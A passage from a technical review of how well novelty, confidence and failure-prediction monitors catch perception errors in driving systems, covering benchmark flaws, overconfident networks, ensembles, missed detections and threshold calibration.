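On the Obstacle Track and LostAndFound-NoKnown, the evaluation counts only pixels in a given road region, so a false alarm on a hedge or a shop window doesn't affect the score. Shoeb and colleagues note that in practice a second network has to outline the drivable area, which reduces the task to separating road from anything else. Some of the tested methods exploit this simplification directly. If the second network wrongly left an obstacle out of the road region, the search would not cover it.

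Before computing the object-level scores, the evaluation deletes predicted regions smaller than 50 pixels. This penalises methods that can find small debris and favours methods that scatter small false alarms over the road, because those false alarms are not counted. For a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a 20-centimetre cube covers about 50 pixels at 57 metres, a distance that a car at 100 km/h travels in about two seconds.

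The evaluation also uses a more favourable threshold than an operator could choose. It tries all thresholds on the labelled test pixels and uses the one with the best pixel-level F1 for the object-level scores, whereas an operator has few labelled unknown objects to tune on. Average precision needs no threshold, but it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a method scores road pixels at 0.88 or below and obstacle pixels at 0.90 or above. The ranking is perfect, but a new camera that raises all scores by 0.03 would push some road pixels above a threshold of 0.89. Shoeb and colleagues warn that some methods have such a narrow range of usable thresholds, and that current metrics do not show it.

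The objects in these test sets are fairly easy to detect. Safety rules limit what researchers can stage on a road, so the scenes are simple and largely lack partly hidden or moving obstacles. The objects pasted into Fishyscapes Static also resemble the pasted outliers in many methods' training data, which may partly explain UNO's FPR95 of 0.04% on that set. The results on LostAndFound-NoKnown are probably more informative, because its boxes and pallets differ considerably from the pasted training objects. Hölle and colleagues reduced FPR95 on that set from 6.63% to 1.20% by replacing a standard classifier with one that models its own uncertainty. Average precision rose from 73.7% to 80.9%, still the lowest of the new classifier's five results.

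### Unknown objects that the detector ignores

Du and colleagues introduced a benchmark for object detectors in 2022, together with a method called VOS. The detector is trained on BDD100K or on Pascal VOC, a set of general photographs with 20 labelled classes. It is then run on photographs from COCO and Open Images that are supposed to contain none of the training classes, so every box it draws on them counts as an error. The benchmark measures how well the novelty score separates these boxes from the ones on ordinary test images.

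*FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) found two faults in this design. The first is that AUROC and FPR95 count only the boxes a detector returns, so they leave out unknown objects that get no box. In one photograph, a detector ignored the camels and reported a car that was not there. If the novelty score flags the car, the benchmark records a success. A standard detector trained on BDD100K returned no boxes on 59% of the Open Images photographs and 45% of the COCO ones, so the published scores cover only the remaining photographs.

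The other fault is that the test images do contain known classes. Montoya and colleagues found 106 images with people or parts of people, 142 with dining tables (a Pascal VOC class) and four with other known objects. Correctly detecting a person in such an image counts as an error.

They removed these images, checked the remaining ones by hand, added new ones and sorted the result into three groups.

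- Near (2,082 images): objects that resemble a Pascal VOC class, such as a zebra when the detector knows horses, or a fox when it knows dogs.
- Far (2,117 images): other objects outside the Pascal VOC classes.
- Farther (3,568 images): the test photographs for detectors trained on BDD100K, which resemble their training data least.

Montoya and colleagues also use the labels of the unknown objects to measure the share that a method finds and marks as unknown, the share it mistakes for a known class, and the precision of its "unknown" boxes. The table shows four results, in percent, for detectors trained on BDD100K and tested on the Open Images part of the farther group. FPR95 has its reversed meaning here, the share of wrong boxes that pass as normal. LaRD scores the detector's internal features.

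| Detector and score | FPR95 | Unknown objects found | Mistaken for a known class | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, softmax confidence | 76.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 14.9 |
| Faster R-CNN, LaRD | 8.6 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 16.5 |
| RT-DETR, softmax confidence | 57.2 | 10.1 | 7.2 | 18.3 |
| RT-DETR, Mahalanobis distance | 1.1 | 14.9 | 0.0 | 12.4 |

The last row's FPR95 is close to perfect, but its detector returned no matching box for about 85% of the unknown objects. A score attached to boxes cannot flag objects that have no box.

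Averaged over detectors, the methods found about 14% of the near objects, which resemble classes the detector knows. In the farther group, scores based on the detector's outputs found about 3% and feature-based scores about 9%. This is the reverse of image classification, where near classes are harder to detect. A detector that knows horses tends to draw a box around a zebra, which can then be scored for novelty, though it also often labels the zebra a horse. The detector is more likely to treat a very strange object as background.

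Recall on the farther photographs is weak evidence of how well the scores would find a tyre on a motorway, because those photographs show everyday objects in everyday places. The labels are also incomplete, so a correct find can count as a false alarm, which makes the measured precision too low. Lowering the detector's confidence threshold would give the novelty score more boxes to assess. The old metrics still have some value, because across all the tests they correlated with every new measure except precision, at between 0.56 and 0.70 in absolute value.

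The same weakness appears in street scenes. Ilyas and colleagues trained VOS on driving images and tested it on real road obstacles, where it found 16 of 557. VOS learns to classify the boxes a detector proposes, but not to propose boxes around unfamiliar objects. The group's own detector found 474 of the same obstacles but also returned 471 false boxes. On the Lost and Found dataset, it found 1,245 of 1,928 obstacles, with 2,565 false boxes.

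### What a good score means for a fleet

The Obstacle Track averages more than one obstacle per test image, while an ordinary drive contains hardly any. This difference affects precision far more than the differences between the leading methods do. Suppose unknown objects make up 0.5% of the road pixels in a test set, and a method catches 95% of them with a false-positive rate of 0.19%. Then 72% of the pixels it flags belong to unknown objects. If only one frame in 100 contains an obstacle, there are about 100 times as many ordinary pixels for each unknown one, and precision falls to 2.4%, while FPR95 stays at 0.19%.

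A false-positive rate over pixels also doesn't determine how many frames a fleet would flag. With 700,000 road pixels per frame, a rate of 0.19% means an average of 1,330 false pixels per frame. If these all fall in a few frames with wet tar patches, only those frames are falsely flagged. If they form one small region in every frame, a trigger that reacts to any such region flags every frame. The benchmarks pool the pixels of the whole test set, so the reported rate is the same in both cases. Even if 2.5% were the rate over frames, a drive with 72,000 frames would produce 1,800 false flags, compared with the 20 uploads in the earlier quota example.

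Combining neighbouring frames should help, because an unknown object in one frame is likely to appear in the next, as *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) argues. It would not remove false detections of tar patches, because those also appear in successive frames.

Pixel scores can in principle help a fleet find lost cargo that the driving software ignored, because they give a value to every part of the road, including places where the detector drew no box. Benchmark scores are a reasonable way to choose between candidate methods for this purpose, but the operator has to use its own recordings to measure the number of useful clips per thousand flags.

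The COOOL dataset contains over 200 dashcam videos with common and uncommon hazards, including kangaroos, wild boars and plastic bags blowing across the road, and records how the drivers reacted. *2COOOL* (AlShami, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a follow-up challenge in which participants build systems that search normal driving data for hazards and accidents and write a report on each incident. This challenge comes closer to the fleet's problem because false flags on ordinary footage count against a method.

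## Does an unusual input mean that perception is wrong?

The road-obstacle benchmarks reward a score for finding unfamiliar things, whereas a fleet operator wants it to find wrong perception outputs. Guérin and colleagues call the search for wrong outputs out-of-model-scope (OMS) detection, because a good monitor should flag exactly those inputs that lie outside the network's scope, the set it gets right. They regard OOD detection as a substitute task, which rests on the belief that a network works well on whatever resembles its training data. (The term has since acquired another meaning. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) applies it to inputs that fail to activate the internal features on which a network's output depends.)

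### Unfamiliar but right, familiar but wrong

A network can be right about an unfamiliar input. Guérin and colleagues took a network that classified 93.7% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly and brightened the images. Accuracy fell to 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. If a monitor flagged every image at factor 2 as unfamiliar, it would reject a correct answer about four times in five. It is also unclear at which factor the images become out-of-distribution, so anyone building a test set has to make a subjective choice.

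A network can also be wrong about a familiar input. The same network misclassified 6.3% of the unaltered test images and even 127 of the 50,000 images it had trained on. The problem is just as real on street scenes. Ferreira and colleagues reported in 2024 that the best segmentation network on Cityscapes reached a mean intersection over union of 84.5% on the dataset's own test images, which come from the same source as its training images. A novelty detector that works as intended will accept all such errors. (Many of them also carry high confidence, for reasons that the next section covers.)

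### What a perfect novelty detector would miss

Guérin and colleagues measured how much these two mismatches matter. They used three familiar datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and SVHN (house numbers). For each one they built nine OOD sets, which gives 27 in all:

- three sets of images from classes the network had no label for;
- three sets of the familiar test images after brightening, blurring or pixelation;
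- three sets of adversarial images, which an attack algorithm had altered almost imperceptibly to make the network fail.

With two network designs, DenseNet and ResNet, this made 54 combinations. They then simulated a perfect OOD detector, which used the known answers to reject every image from an OOD set and accept every familiar one, and compared its decisions with the network's actual errors.

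On new classes, the perfect detector's median recall was below 0.93, so in most of these combinations it missed more than 7% of the network's errors. Recall was lower still for changed conditions and adversarial images. Precision was 1 for new classes because a network with no label for an object cannot classify it correctly. It was much lower for the other two types, since the network still classified many of the altered images correctly.

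The network's accuracies on the brightened images show where such figures come from. The table is based on an assumed 10,000 unaltered test images, of which the network gets 630 wrong, and 10,000 unfamiliar ones.

| Unfamiliar images | Network's errors on them | Recall of a perfect OOD detector | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness factor 2 | 1,960 | 76% | 20% |
| Brightness factor 3 | 4,480 | 88% | 45% |
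| Brightness factor 4 | 6,210 | 91% | 62% |
| New classes | 10,000 | 94% | 100% |

Recall in the table depends heavily on the equal mix of familiar and new-class images. If there were 1,000 familiar images for every new-class image, the network would make about 63 errors on familiar images for each error on a new class, and the perfect detector would catch 1.6% of all errors. The images in this experiment are small, centred pictures, so we can't use the 0.93 or the table to predict results for street scenes. But the arithmetic applies to any network that makes some mistakes on ordinary inputs, and ordinary inputs are by far the most common on the road.

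### Choosing between monitors

An OOD test might still be useful if it ranked the monitors correctly. To check this, Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors across the 54 combinations. Four use the logits. These are the maximum softmax probability and the energy score, each with and without ReAct, which clips the largest activations in the network's last layer. The other two, the Mahalanobis distance and Outside-the-Box, use internal features. Outside-the-Box draws boxes around the training features of each class and flags anything outside them.

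The monitors ranked differently depending on the test. Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall for the network's errors, but not for the OOD images. The benefit of ReAct was also easier to see in the error test. An OOD test counts a flag on a misclassified familiar photograph as a false alarm, whereas an error test counts it as a hit, so a monitor that flags images readily can do worse on the first test and better on the second. The comparison favors the five monitors that need a threshold, because each used the one that gave the best F1 score.

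The choice of target also affects how engineers should fit a monitor. If the aim is to catch errors, training images that the network gets wrong are bad examples of normal data. Leaving them out raised the average recall of a simple Outside-the-Box monitor from 0.75 to 0.77 and left its average precision at 0.68, a small gain for a step that takes almost no extra effort.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of how little a monitor's flags may reveal about errors. The team trained a small CIFAR-10 classifier and built two monitors with the same outlier-detection method, one using the classifier's own features and the other using features from a separate autoencoder. The test images included brightened copies. Converted into rates, the results show that the monitor using the classifier's features flagged about 23%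 of both the wrong and the right predictions, which is no better than flagging at random. The autoencoder version flagged 57% of the wrong predictions, but also 45% of the right ones. It was much better than the other monitor at detecting brightened images, so a test that measured only this ability would have hidden most of its false alarms on correct predictions.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that uncertainty scores confuse being uncertain with being OOD, and that feature-based scores confuse being far away in feature space with being OOD. It finds that larger models, better estimates of epistemic uncertainty and training on sample outliers do not remove the confusion. This criticism is less damaging for a fleet, because perception may well have got an ambiguous but familiar scene wrong, even if a high uncertainty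 score there counts as a false alarm in an OOD test. Whether perception was wrong has to be measured. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set monitor thresholds, judges a monitor by whether it rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, whatever the origin of the input.

### Finding the images with missed people

The clearest recent test of this kind for object detectors comes from Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch's *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026). They ran YOLOv8, a widely used detector, on the everyday photographs of the COCO dataset and called an image unsafe if the detector missed at least one person. They then measured how well several scores separate unsafe images from safe ones. The second column of the table covers COCO-O, a set of unfamiliar images that includes cartoons, sketches, tattoos and bad weather.

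| Score | AUROC on familiar photographs (%) | AUROC on COCO-O (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM (correlations between feature channels) | 52.5 | 52.4 |
| ViM (the part of a feature vector outside the main directions of the training features) | 53.3 | 66.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | 54.3 | 68.9 |
| Failure predictor | 92.9 | 80.3 |

On familiar photographs, the three novelty scores were barely better than guessing at finding errors. All except GRAM did better on COCO-O, because the unfamiliar style there caused some people to be missed. So a novelty score can find errors to the extent that unfamiliarity causes them.

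The failure predictor in the last row learned from examples of the detector's failures. It combines YOLOv8's internal features with features from DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. Two small networks convert these features into vectors of 64 numbers. Training makes the vectors point the same way when the detector found everyone and in different directions when it missed someone. The score is the cosine of the angle between the vectors.

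The comparison is uneven, as Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge, because the novelty scores used no failure labels. A fairer comparison is with a monitor that used the same labels but only the DINO features. Zimmermann and colleagues set each monitor to reject 5% of the safe images, then measured the share of people that the detector found in the remaining images. The detector found 64.3% without a monitor, 69.1% with the DINO-only monitor and 84.5% with the full predictor. The labels alone therefore do not explain the gain, and the detector's own features matter too. Part of the improvement comes from rejecting crowded images with many missed people, and the 84.5% does not show how many images the monitor rejected.

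The threshold transferred poorly to unfamiliar images. On COCO-O, the predictor raised the share of people found from 29.1% to only 34.2%, and nearest neighbours reached 32.8%. On sketches, ViM did better than the predictor, 34.1% to 29.5%. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of about 85% for new domains too, but its own results contradict this. A monitor trained on past failures can miss kinds of failure that were not in its training data. None of these images came from a driving dataset.

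### Predicting when a driving network will fail

Some driving networks produce a steering angle directly from the camera image, with no boxes or classes in between. It is hard to call a single angle right or wrong, because the ideal angle is unknown and many would be acceptable. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Calzana and colleagues, 2019) therefore judges the behaviour of the whole vehicle, and defines a misbehaviour as a violation of the system's requirements caused by the network's outputs. In the paper's tests, this meant a collision or leaving the road.

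SelfOracle is an autoencoder trained on images from ordinary sunny driving, and its novelty score is the error in rebuilding an image. The alarm threshold is the error that only 5% or 1% of ordinary images should exceed, estimated from a gamma distribution fitted to the errors on those images. The 72 simulated runs combined three networks, three tracks and eight conditions, seven of which added changing daylight, rain, snow or fog. An alarm counted as a hit only if it came more than four seconds before the misbehaviour.

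At the 5% setting, the best version caught 77% of the misbehaviours. It raised alarms in 11.9% of the stretches of unfamiliar driving in which no misbehaviour followed, compared with 4.6% in sunny weather. Because uneventful stretches were far more common than failures, it raised 405 correct alarms and 1,027 false ones, a precision of 28%. Stocco and colleagues explain that these tracks differed from the training conditions even where the weather was not bad enough to make the car fail. This low precision is hard to infer from the monitor's AUROC of 0.92. The 1% setting almost eliminated false alarms in sunny weather but caught only 56% of the misbehaviours.

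Each network in this study could drive several laps in sunshine without failing, so the test contained almost no failures in familiar scenes. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) added such failures by using recordings of deliberately faulty networks driving in familiar sunshine, along with runs in extreme and moderate weather. The table shows recall and precision, in percent, averaged over windows ending one, two and three seconds before the failure. ThirdEye scores the network's attention maps, which show the parts of the image that most influence its output.

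| Monitor | Extreme weather: recall / precision | Moderate weather: recall / precision | Faulty networks in sunshine: recall / precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 95 / 72 | 84 / 44 | 57 / 65 |
| ThirdEye | 94 / 19 | 75 / 12 | 95 / 43 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | 96 / 22 | 83 / 26 | 95 / 63 |
| Ensemble of five | 100 / 42 | 89 / 91 | 92 / 100 |

SelfOracle's recall was 95% in extreme weather but 57% when the scene was familiar and the network was at fault. Three seconds before the failure, it was 41%. The ensemble, which scores how much its members' steering angles differ, kept a recall of 92%.

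To get that result, Grewal and colleagues scored recorded drives with fault-free networks they had trained themselves, so the ensemble's disagreement apparently did not measure the uncertainty of the faulty network that was driving. It may have reflected camera views that careful drivers seldom produce, recorded as the car drifted towards the edge of the road. The precision figures are also fragile, because the false alarms came from a single sunny run for each of the three groups, and each method used its own best threshold.

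The usefulness of a novelty score can depend on the driving system it monitors. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes Foresee, a method that focuses testing on the moments of a simulated drive with the highest forecast risk. Across two driving systems, Interfuser and Transfuser, tests chosen with Foresee had a failure rate 129% higher than randomly chosen tests and 38% higher than tests chosen with SelfOracle, a novelty score. The separate figures for the two systems imply that SelfOracle exposed about twice as many failures as random choice on Interfuser, but only about 13% more on Transfuser.

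A monitor's success at flagging detection errors doesn't show how many accidents it prevents. In one test by Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, a simulated pedestrian stepped out between parked cars. The monitor combined a check on image contrast with a check for detection boxes that appear implausibly. It flagged about 76% of the frames with a detection error and 9% of the others, but it prevented only half of the accidents and cut the car's driving time by 80%.

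### What a familiarity check still offers

A classifier that meets an object of a truly new class will misclassify it, which explains the precision of 1 in the experiment by Guérin and colleagues. Ferreira and colleagues add that after such a flag, the system should not count on getting a better estimate from the same network. Noise from a bad sensor can call for filtering or a backup sensor, but filtering cannot add a missing class to the network.

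Error-based tests can miss these cases. Suppose a driving dataset has no label for sofas and a detector ignores a sofa in the road. Software that compares the detector's boxes with the labels counts the frame as correct, because the sofa isn't labeled. A novelty score may flag that frame. An operator has to label unknown objects before the error test can count the miss.

The other advantage is that a familiarity check needs no examples of failure. SelfOracle learned only from ordinary driving, and Stocco and colleagues point out that engineers who already had data from the unexpected conditions would use it to train a better network. The failure predictor of Zimmermann and colleagues, by contrast, needed tens of thousands of photographs with every person labelled. When the detector changes, engineers can reuse the labels, but they have to recompute the detector's errors and retrain the predictor.

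An operator can also calibrate an existing novelty score against perception errors. Sinha and colleagues decide how large an error in estimated position their aircraft's controller can tolerate, then calibrate the score to trigger when the error exceeds that limit. Their guarantee holds even if the score predicts error poorly, but the system then hands over to its fallback more often. In each of 20 simulated runs, rain began after 20 seconds and the position estimates failed immediately. Without the fallback, every aircraft left the runway. Unfamiliar inputs and perception errors coincided almost perfectly in these runs, but establishing this required some examples of failure.

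Dario and colleagues propose using both kinds of check and classifying them by what they examine. An OOD monitor uses only the input, while any monitor that uses the network's features or outputs is an OMS monitor and must be evaluated on how well it detects the network's errors. Energy scores and the Mahalanobis distance, usually presented as OOD detectors, therefore belong to the second group. An unusual feature vector may come from an unusual image or from the network misreading an ordinary one, and these scores don't distinguish between the two.

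One design for runway detection runs its checks in sequence. Software first tests whether the aircraft's position and attitude meet the specified landing conditions. It then compares the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges with the range in the training images. After the detector runs, a final monitor compares the detector's logits with those of correct detections from training. A fleet could order its triggers the same way and log which one fired, so that a reviewer would know whether the flag concerned the weather or the network.

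An operator already has most of what it needs to test such a chain against errors, because labelled drives and the detector's outputs on them are enough to count the errors each signal catches. Guérin and colleagues recommend adding unfamiliar samples, which studies of error detection seldom include, to these test sets. Ferreira and colleagues would include every threat identified in the safety analysis, because a monitor that catches errors in fog may miss them in ordinary daylight.

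## Which perception errors come with high confidence or no output at all?

A familiarity check misses the errors a network makes on ordinary scenes. A confidence check would catch them if the score dropped whenever the network was wrong, but often it doesn't. A detector can give an object the wrong class with a score of 0.96, or return no box for it and therefore no score.

### Confidence far from the training data

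Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large family of networks becomes more confident as inputs move away from the training data. The family covers networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Each image switches some units on and the rest off. For any fixed on/off pattern, the network computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant.

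The proof follows an image while a factor α multiplies all its values and keeps growing.

1. The number of on/off patterns is finite, and the inputs that share a pattern form a convex region. A straight path that leaves such a region never returns to it.
2. Beyond some α, the path therefore stays in one region for good. Each class's logit is then a straight line in α, z_k = s_k · α + a_k, with slope s_k and constant a_k.
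3. The class with the steepest slope pulls ahead of the others without limit, so its softmax probability approaches 1. The only exception is a tie for the steepest slope, which ordinary training hardly ever produces.

Suppose the slope is 0.5 for car and 0.3 for truck, and both constants are zero. The probability of "car" is 0.55 at α = 1, 0.88 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 50. Temperature scaling with T = 2 halves the gap between the logits, so the network reaches 0.99995 at α = 100 instead. The energy score does no better. At α = 50 the car logit is 25 and the energy is about −25, which marks the input as far more familiar than the −4.17 in the earlier example.

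The same lines lead to a different result in a detector with a sigmoid for each class, where a class's score goes to 1 if its logit rises and to 0 if it falls. If every class's logit falls, the detector classifies the region as background with near certainty.

Camera pixels have a maximum value, so no real image can be arbitrarily far from the training data, and Hein and colleagues say that the theorem does not directly cover images. To test how much of the effect remains, they multiplied random noise images until the confidence of a network trained on CIFAR-10 reached 99.9%. The median factor needed was 8.1. They then clipped the pixel values to the permitted range, and the network's confidence stayed above 95% on 99.9% of the noise images.

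The result was milder for real photographs, with average confidence of 0.95 on the network's own test images and 0.80 on house numbers. Hein and colleagues then trained the network to spread its probability evenly over the classes on noise images, including the variations of each noise image that made it most confident. Average confidence on house numbers fell to 0.26, with no loss of accuracy on the normal test images. But average confidence was still 0.76 on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like CIFAR-10's but show different things. A sofa on a road, filmed by the fleet's usual camera, is probably closer to the CIFAR-100 case than to the noise.

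The proof applies only to networks that are linear within each region, so it doesn't cover the attention layers in many recent detectors, which may or may not behave the same way.

### Unknown objects with familiar labels

Object detectors, unlike image classifiers, learn to reject background, but this does not reliably stop them from mistaking unknown objects for known ones. In *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection*, Dhamija, Günther and colleagues (2020) ran detectors trained on the 20 classes of Pascal VOC on photographs of other things, such as elephants, clocks and wrenches. In their examples, Faster R-CNN output "cow" with confidence 0.96 and "horse" with 0.93, and RetinaNet output "cow" with 0.77.

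The reason depends on how the detector rejects background.

- **A background class.** Faster R-CNN adds "background" to its list of classes and learns it from image regions without a labelled object. Those regions can only ever contain a small sample of everything that isn't on the list. Grass and sky are well covered, elephants are not.
- **One yes-or-no score per class.** RetinaNet decides separately for each class whether it is present. An unknown object should score low on all of them, but nothing in the training limits the score for inputs far from the examples.
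- **An objectness score.** Early YOLO detectors first estimate whether a region contains any known object. Dhamija and colleagues found that this score is also high for many unknown objects, so it works more like a general detector of things.

Even when an object belongs to a known class, the background class can have a higher probability than the correct one. The software therefore checks each object class against the threshold separately and keeps any that passes, so a box can be kept even when background has the highest probability.

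The table shows how often a detector gave unknown objects a known label in a benchmark by Montoya and colleagues, as percentages of the annotated unknown objects in their COCO photographs. Boxes from the detector, Faster R-CNN, were marked as unknown if their softmax confidence fell below a threshold that 95% of familiar boxes pass. The last column is what remains after subtracting the other two.

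| Unknown objects | Marked as unknown | Reported as a known class | No matching box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near (detector trained on Pascal VOC) | 10.2 | 33.5 | 56.3 |
| Far (detector trained on Pascal VOC) | 5.2 | 15.2 | 79.6 |
| Farther (detector trained on BDD100K) | 1.9 | 3.3 | 94.8 |

Of the unknown objects that resembled known classes and received a box, about three quarters had a confidence in the normal range. As objects became less like the known classes, fewer received a wrong label and more received no box at all. For the driving detector, confidence could have flagged only about one unknown object in twenty. The test images were everyday photographs, so the rates in road scenes could be quite different. The choice of score also matters, since the energy score cut the 33.5% to 16.0%.

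### Errors that every ensemble member makes

An ensemble exposes an error only if its members disagree. Hein's theorem implies that each ReLU member becomes confident far from the training data, but it doesn't determine which class the member predicts. If all members confidently predict "cow", their mutual information is close to zero, as in the earlier entropy example.

The members of a deep ensemble are likely to give the same label because they usually differ only in their random starting points and the order of the training images. They share the images, the labels, the list of classes and often a pretrained backbone. If there is no class for elephants, each member can only label an elephant as one of the same 20 classes or report nothing, and "cow" is the closest class for all of them.

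Suppose each of five detectors misses 10% of pedestrians. If the misses were independent, all five would miss the same person once in 100,000 cases. Now suppose all five miss the same 4% of pedestrians, perhaps because those people wear something absent from the training images, and each detector independently misses 6.25% of the rest. Each detector still misses 10% overall, but disagreement between the detectors gives no warning for 40% of any one detector's errors.

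An operator can measure this share on labelled drives by counting how often all members are wrong about the same object. The published results described earlier don't measure it separately, though the deep ensemble's poor performance on road obstacles is consistent with the argument. The ensemble of Grewal and colleagues did much better, but its fault-free members didn't share the fault they were used to detect. In a fleet, the ensemble and the detector under test would normally be trained on the same data.

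Hein and colleagues are also pessimistic. Citing a study of medical images, they write that dropout and ensembles help with calibration on familiar data but cannot be used for out-of-distribution detection. The driving results don't support a claim that strong, given how well the ensemble of Grewal and colleagues did.

### Confident mistakes learned from labels

A network can also learn its mistake from the people who labelled the data. The usual training loss for a yes-or-no score p, when a fraction q of similar training examples carry the label "yes", averages

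L = −q · ln p − (1 − q) · ln(1 − p)

and is lowest at p = q. A well-trained network therefore tends to reproduce the labellers' habits, within the limits of what it can tell apart.

Confidence scores can reveal inconsistent labelling, but not a mistake that labellers make consistently. If labellers call 80% of people on electric scooters pedestrians and 20% cyclists, the best score for "pedestrian" is 0.8, so the remaining doubt is visible. If the labelling instructions make everyone choose "pedestrian", the best score is 1.

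Missing labels have the same effect. If labellers overlook 5% of distant people at random, the score for distant people drops only to 0.95. If labellers are instructed to skip everyone sitting inside a vehicle, the network learns to score those people 0, as background. All ensemble members learn the same thing. Labellers normally follow the same instructions for the validation images, so the detector's measured accuracy and calibration error look fine as well.

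Public datasets contain labelling gaps of this kind. Montoya and colleagues found unlabelled people, and photographs of dining tables in which the spoons, knives, glasses and food were labelled but the table was not. A detector trained on those photographs would have received the table as an example of background.

### Objects without a box

A typical detector makes around 1,000 predictions per image, and most of them correctly classify a region as background, such as asphalt, walls or sky. Suppose one region covers a pedestrian and the network gives background 0.60, pedestrian 0.35 and cyclist 0.05. The software drops the candidate because 0.35 is below the threshold of 0.5, but the recorded scores still hint at a pedestrian. If the network instead gives background 0.98 and pedestrian 0.02, the scores look like those of hundreds of regions in the same image that really are empty, so the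 high maximum softmax value doesn't distinguish the missed pedestrian from them.

This kind of error is more common in data from a new place. In an experiment by Oksuz and colleagues, summarised by Taylor and colleagues, a "self-aware" detector missed 58.1% of the objects, and 13.2% of its boxes were wrong. The detector, a Faster R-CNN variant, can reject whole images and recalibrates its scores, but its thresholds came from the dataset it was trained on.

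At these rates, a detector would find 419 of 1,000 real objects, miss 581 and produce about 64 wrong boxes. About 90% of the errors were misses, so a score that flagged every wrong box would have caught only one error in ten. A box counted as a match if its overlap with the object reached 0.1, rather than the usual 0.5, so badly placed boxes don't explain the misses.

Taylor and colleagues also describe work by Kuzucu and colleagues on Foggy Cityscapes, where isotonic regression cut a calibration error from 18.5 to 10.0, but the fog still degraded detection. Recalibration improved the probabilities on the boxes the detector still produced but did not recover the objects it had missed.

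### Predicting a miss from the whole image

A detector gives no score for an object it misses, so a monitor has to assess the image around the object. Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction, Zimmermann and colleagues' method from the previous section, does this for missed people.

The training labels came from YOLOv8's failures on 64,115 COCO photographs containing people. A person counted as missed if no box reached both an overlap of 0.5 and a confidence of 0.5. Zimmermann and colleagues trained on 90% of the images and used the rest to set the threshold. The test set had 2,693 other photographs with 10,777 people, of whom the detector missed about 3,850.

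The predictor reads YOLOv8's internal features at three resolutions, for small, medium and large objects. Attention layers share information between the resolutions, then combine it with DINO's summary of the same image. The predictor accepts an image if the cosine between the two final vectors is above 0.843. Two unrelated vectors of 64 numbers nearly always have a cosine near 0, so an input that disrupts either network should tend to raise an alarm.

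With 5% of the safe images rejected, the share of people found in the accepted images rose from 64.3% to 84.5%, as described earlier. Rejecting images at random would have left the share at 64.3%. The three novelty scores on the detector's features (GRAM, nearest neighbours and ViM) did hardly better than that, at 65.1% to 65.5%.

The design seems to matter less than the labels and the detector's features. The figure was 83.7% with an ordinary classifier output in place of the cosine, and 82.3% without any attention layers. Four foundation models gave between 84.4% and 85.1%.

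The gain shrinks when the image style changes. The table shows the percentage of people found in accepted images for five of the six COCO-O groups, using the same threshold as for ordinary COCO photographs.

| Images | No monitor | Nearest neighbours | Failure predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO test photographs | 64.3 | 65.1 | 84.5 |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1 | 68.3 | 71.4 |
| Paintings | 29.7 | 32.8 | 36.2 |
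| Handmade figures | 31.5 | 38.5 | 37.0 |
| Cartoons | 13.2 | 14.3 | 19.3 |
| Tattoos | 9.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |

The weather row is more relevant to a fleet operator than the tattoo row. The detector found a slightly larger share of the people in bad weather than in the ordinary photographs, so the weather had not made its task much harder overall. Yet the gain from the predictor that monitors it fell from 20 percentage points to 5, so the change in conditions apparently hurt the predictor more than the detector.

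All these images are everyday photographs, so they don't show how the predictor would perform on dashcam footage, where people are smaller and the same street fills thousands of frames. Zimmermann and colleagues list other limits. A second large network has to run alongside the detector, and they have not timed it. The predictor outputs one number per image, so a reviewer learns that the detector may have missed a person but not where. Training also needs labelled failures, and if the labellers overlooked a person, missing that person doesn't count as a failure.

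Researchers had tried to predict misses in driving before this, and Zimmermann and colleagues describe two of the methods. Introspective false negative prediction, by Yang and colleagues (not the Yang group that split the detector's queries), predicts missed objects from the detector's uncertainty. A method by Yatbaz and colleagues monitors activation patterns in the early layers of 3D detectors. Both rely on signals from inside the detector, which Zimmermann and colleagues argue can look normal while the detector is failing. But their comparison did not include these earlier predictors, so the advantage over them is unproven.

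### Lowering the threshold

Many missed objects may be among the candidates that the detector dropped, in which case a lower threshold would bring them back. This may apply to many of the 3,850 missed people in the COCO test, since the confidence threshold of 0.5 was fairly strict. Zimmermann and colleagues did not compare their predictor with lowering the threshold.

Taylor and colleagues did measure what a lower threshold costs. They used conformal risk control, which picks the highest threshold that keeps the average share of missed objects within a budget. If R is the miss rate on n labelled calibration images and the budget is 20%, the rule requires

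n / (n + 1) · R + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ 0.20

With 100 images, R may be at most 19.2%. The small margin accounts for the limited sample, and the guarantee holds on average for new images from the same conditions.

On DAWN, a set of about 1,000 real traffic photographs in fog, rain, snow and sand, separate thresholds for each kind of weather kept the miss rate between 18.8% and 19.4%, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. A single threshold for all weather gave a 25.1% miss rate in fog. At night on BDD100K, the same 20% limit on misses led to the 43 to 117 false alarms per image mentioned earlier, so this approach works well in some conditions and very badly in others.

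Their proposed improvement gives each candidate its own probability p of being a real object. If one avoided miss is worth λ false alarms, dropping the candidate has an expected cost of λ · p and keeping it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Keeping is therefore the cheaper choice when

p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

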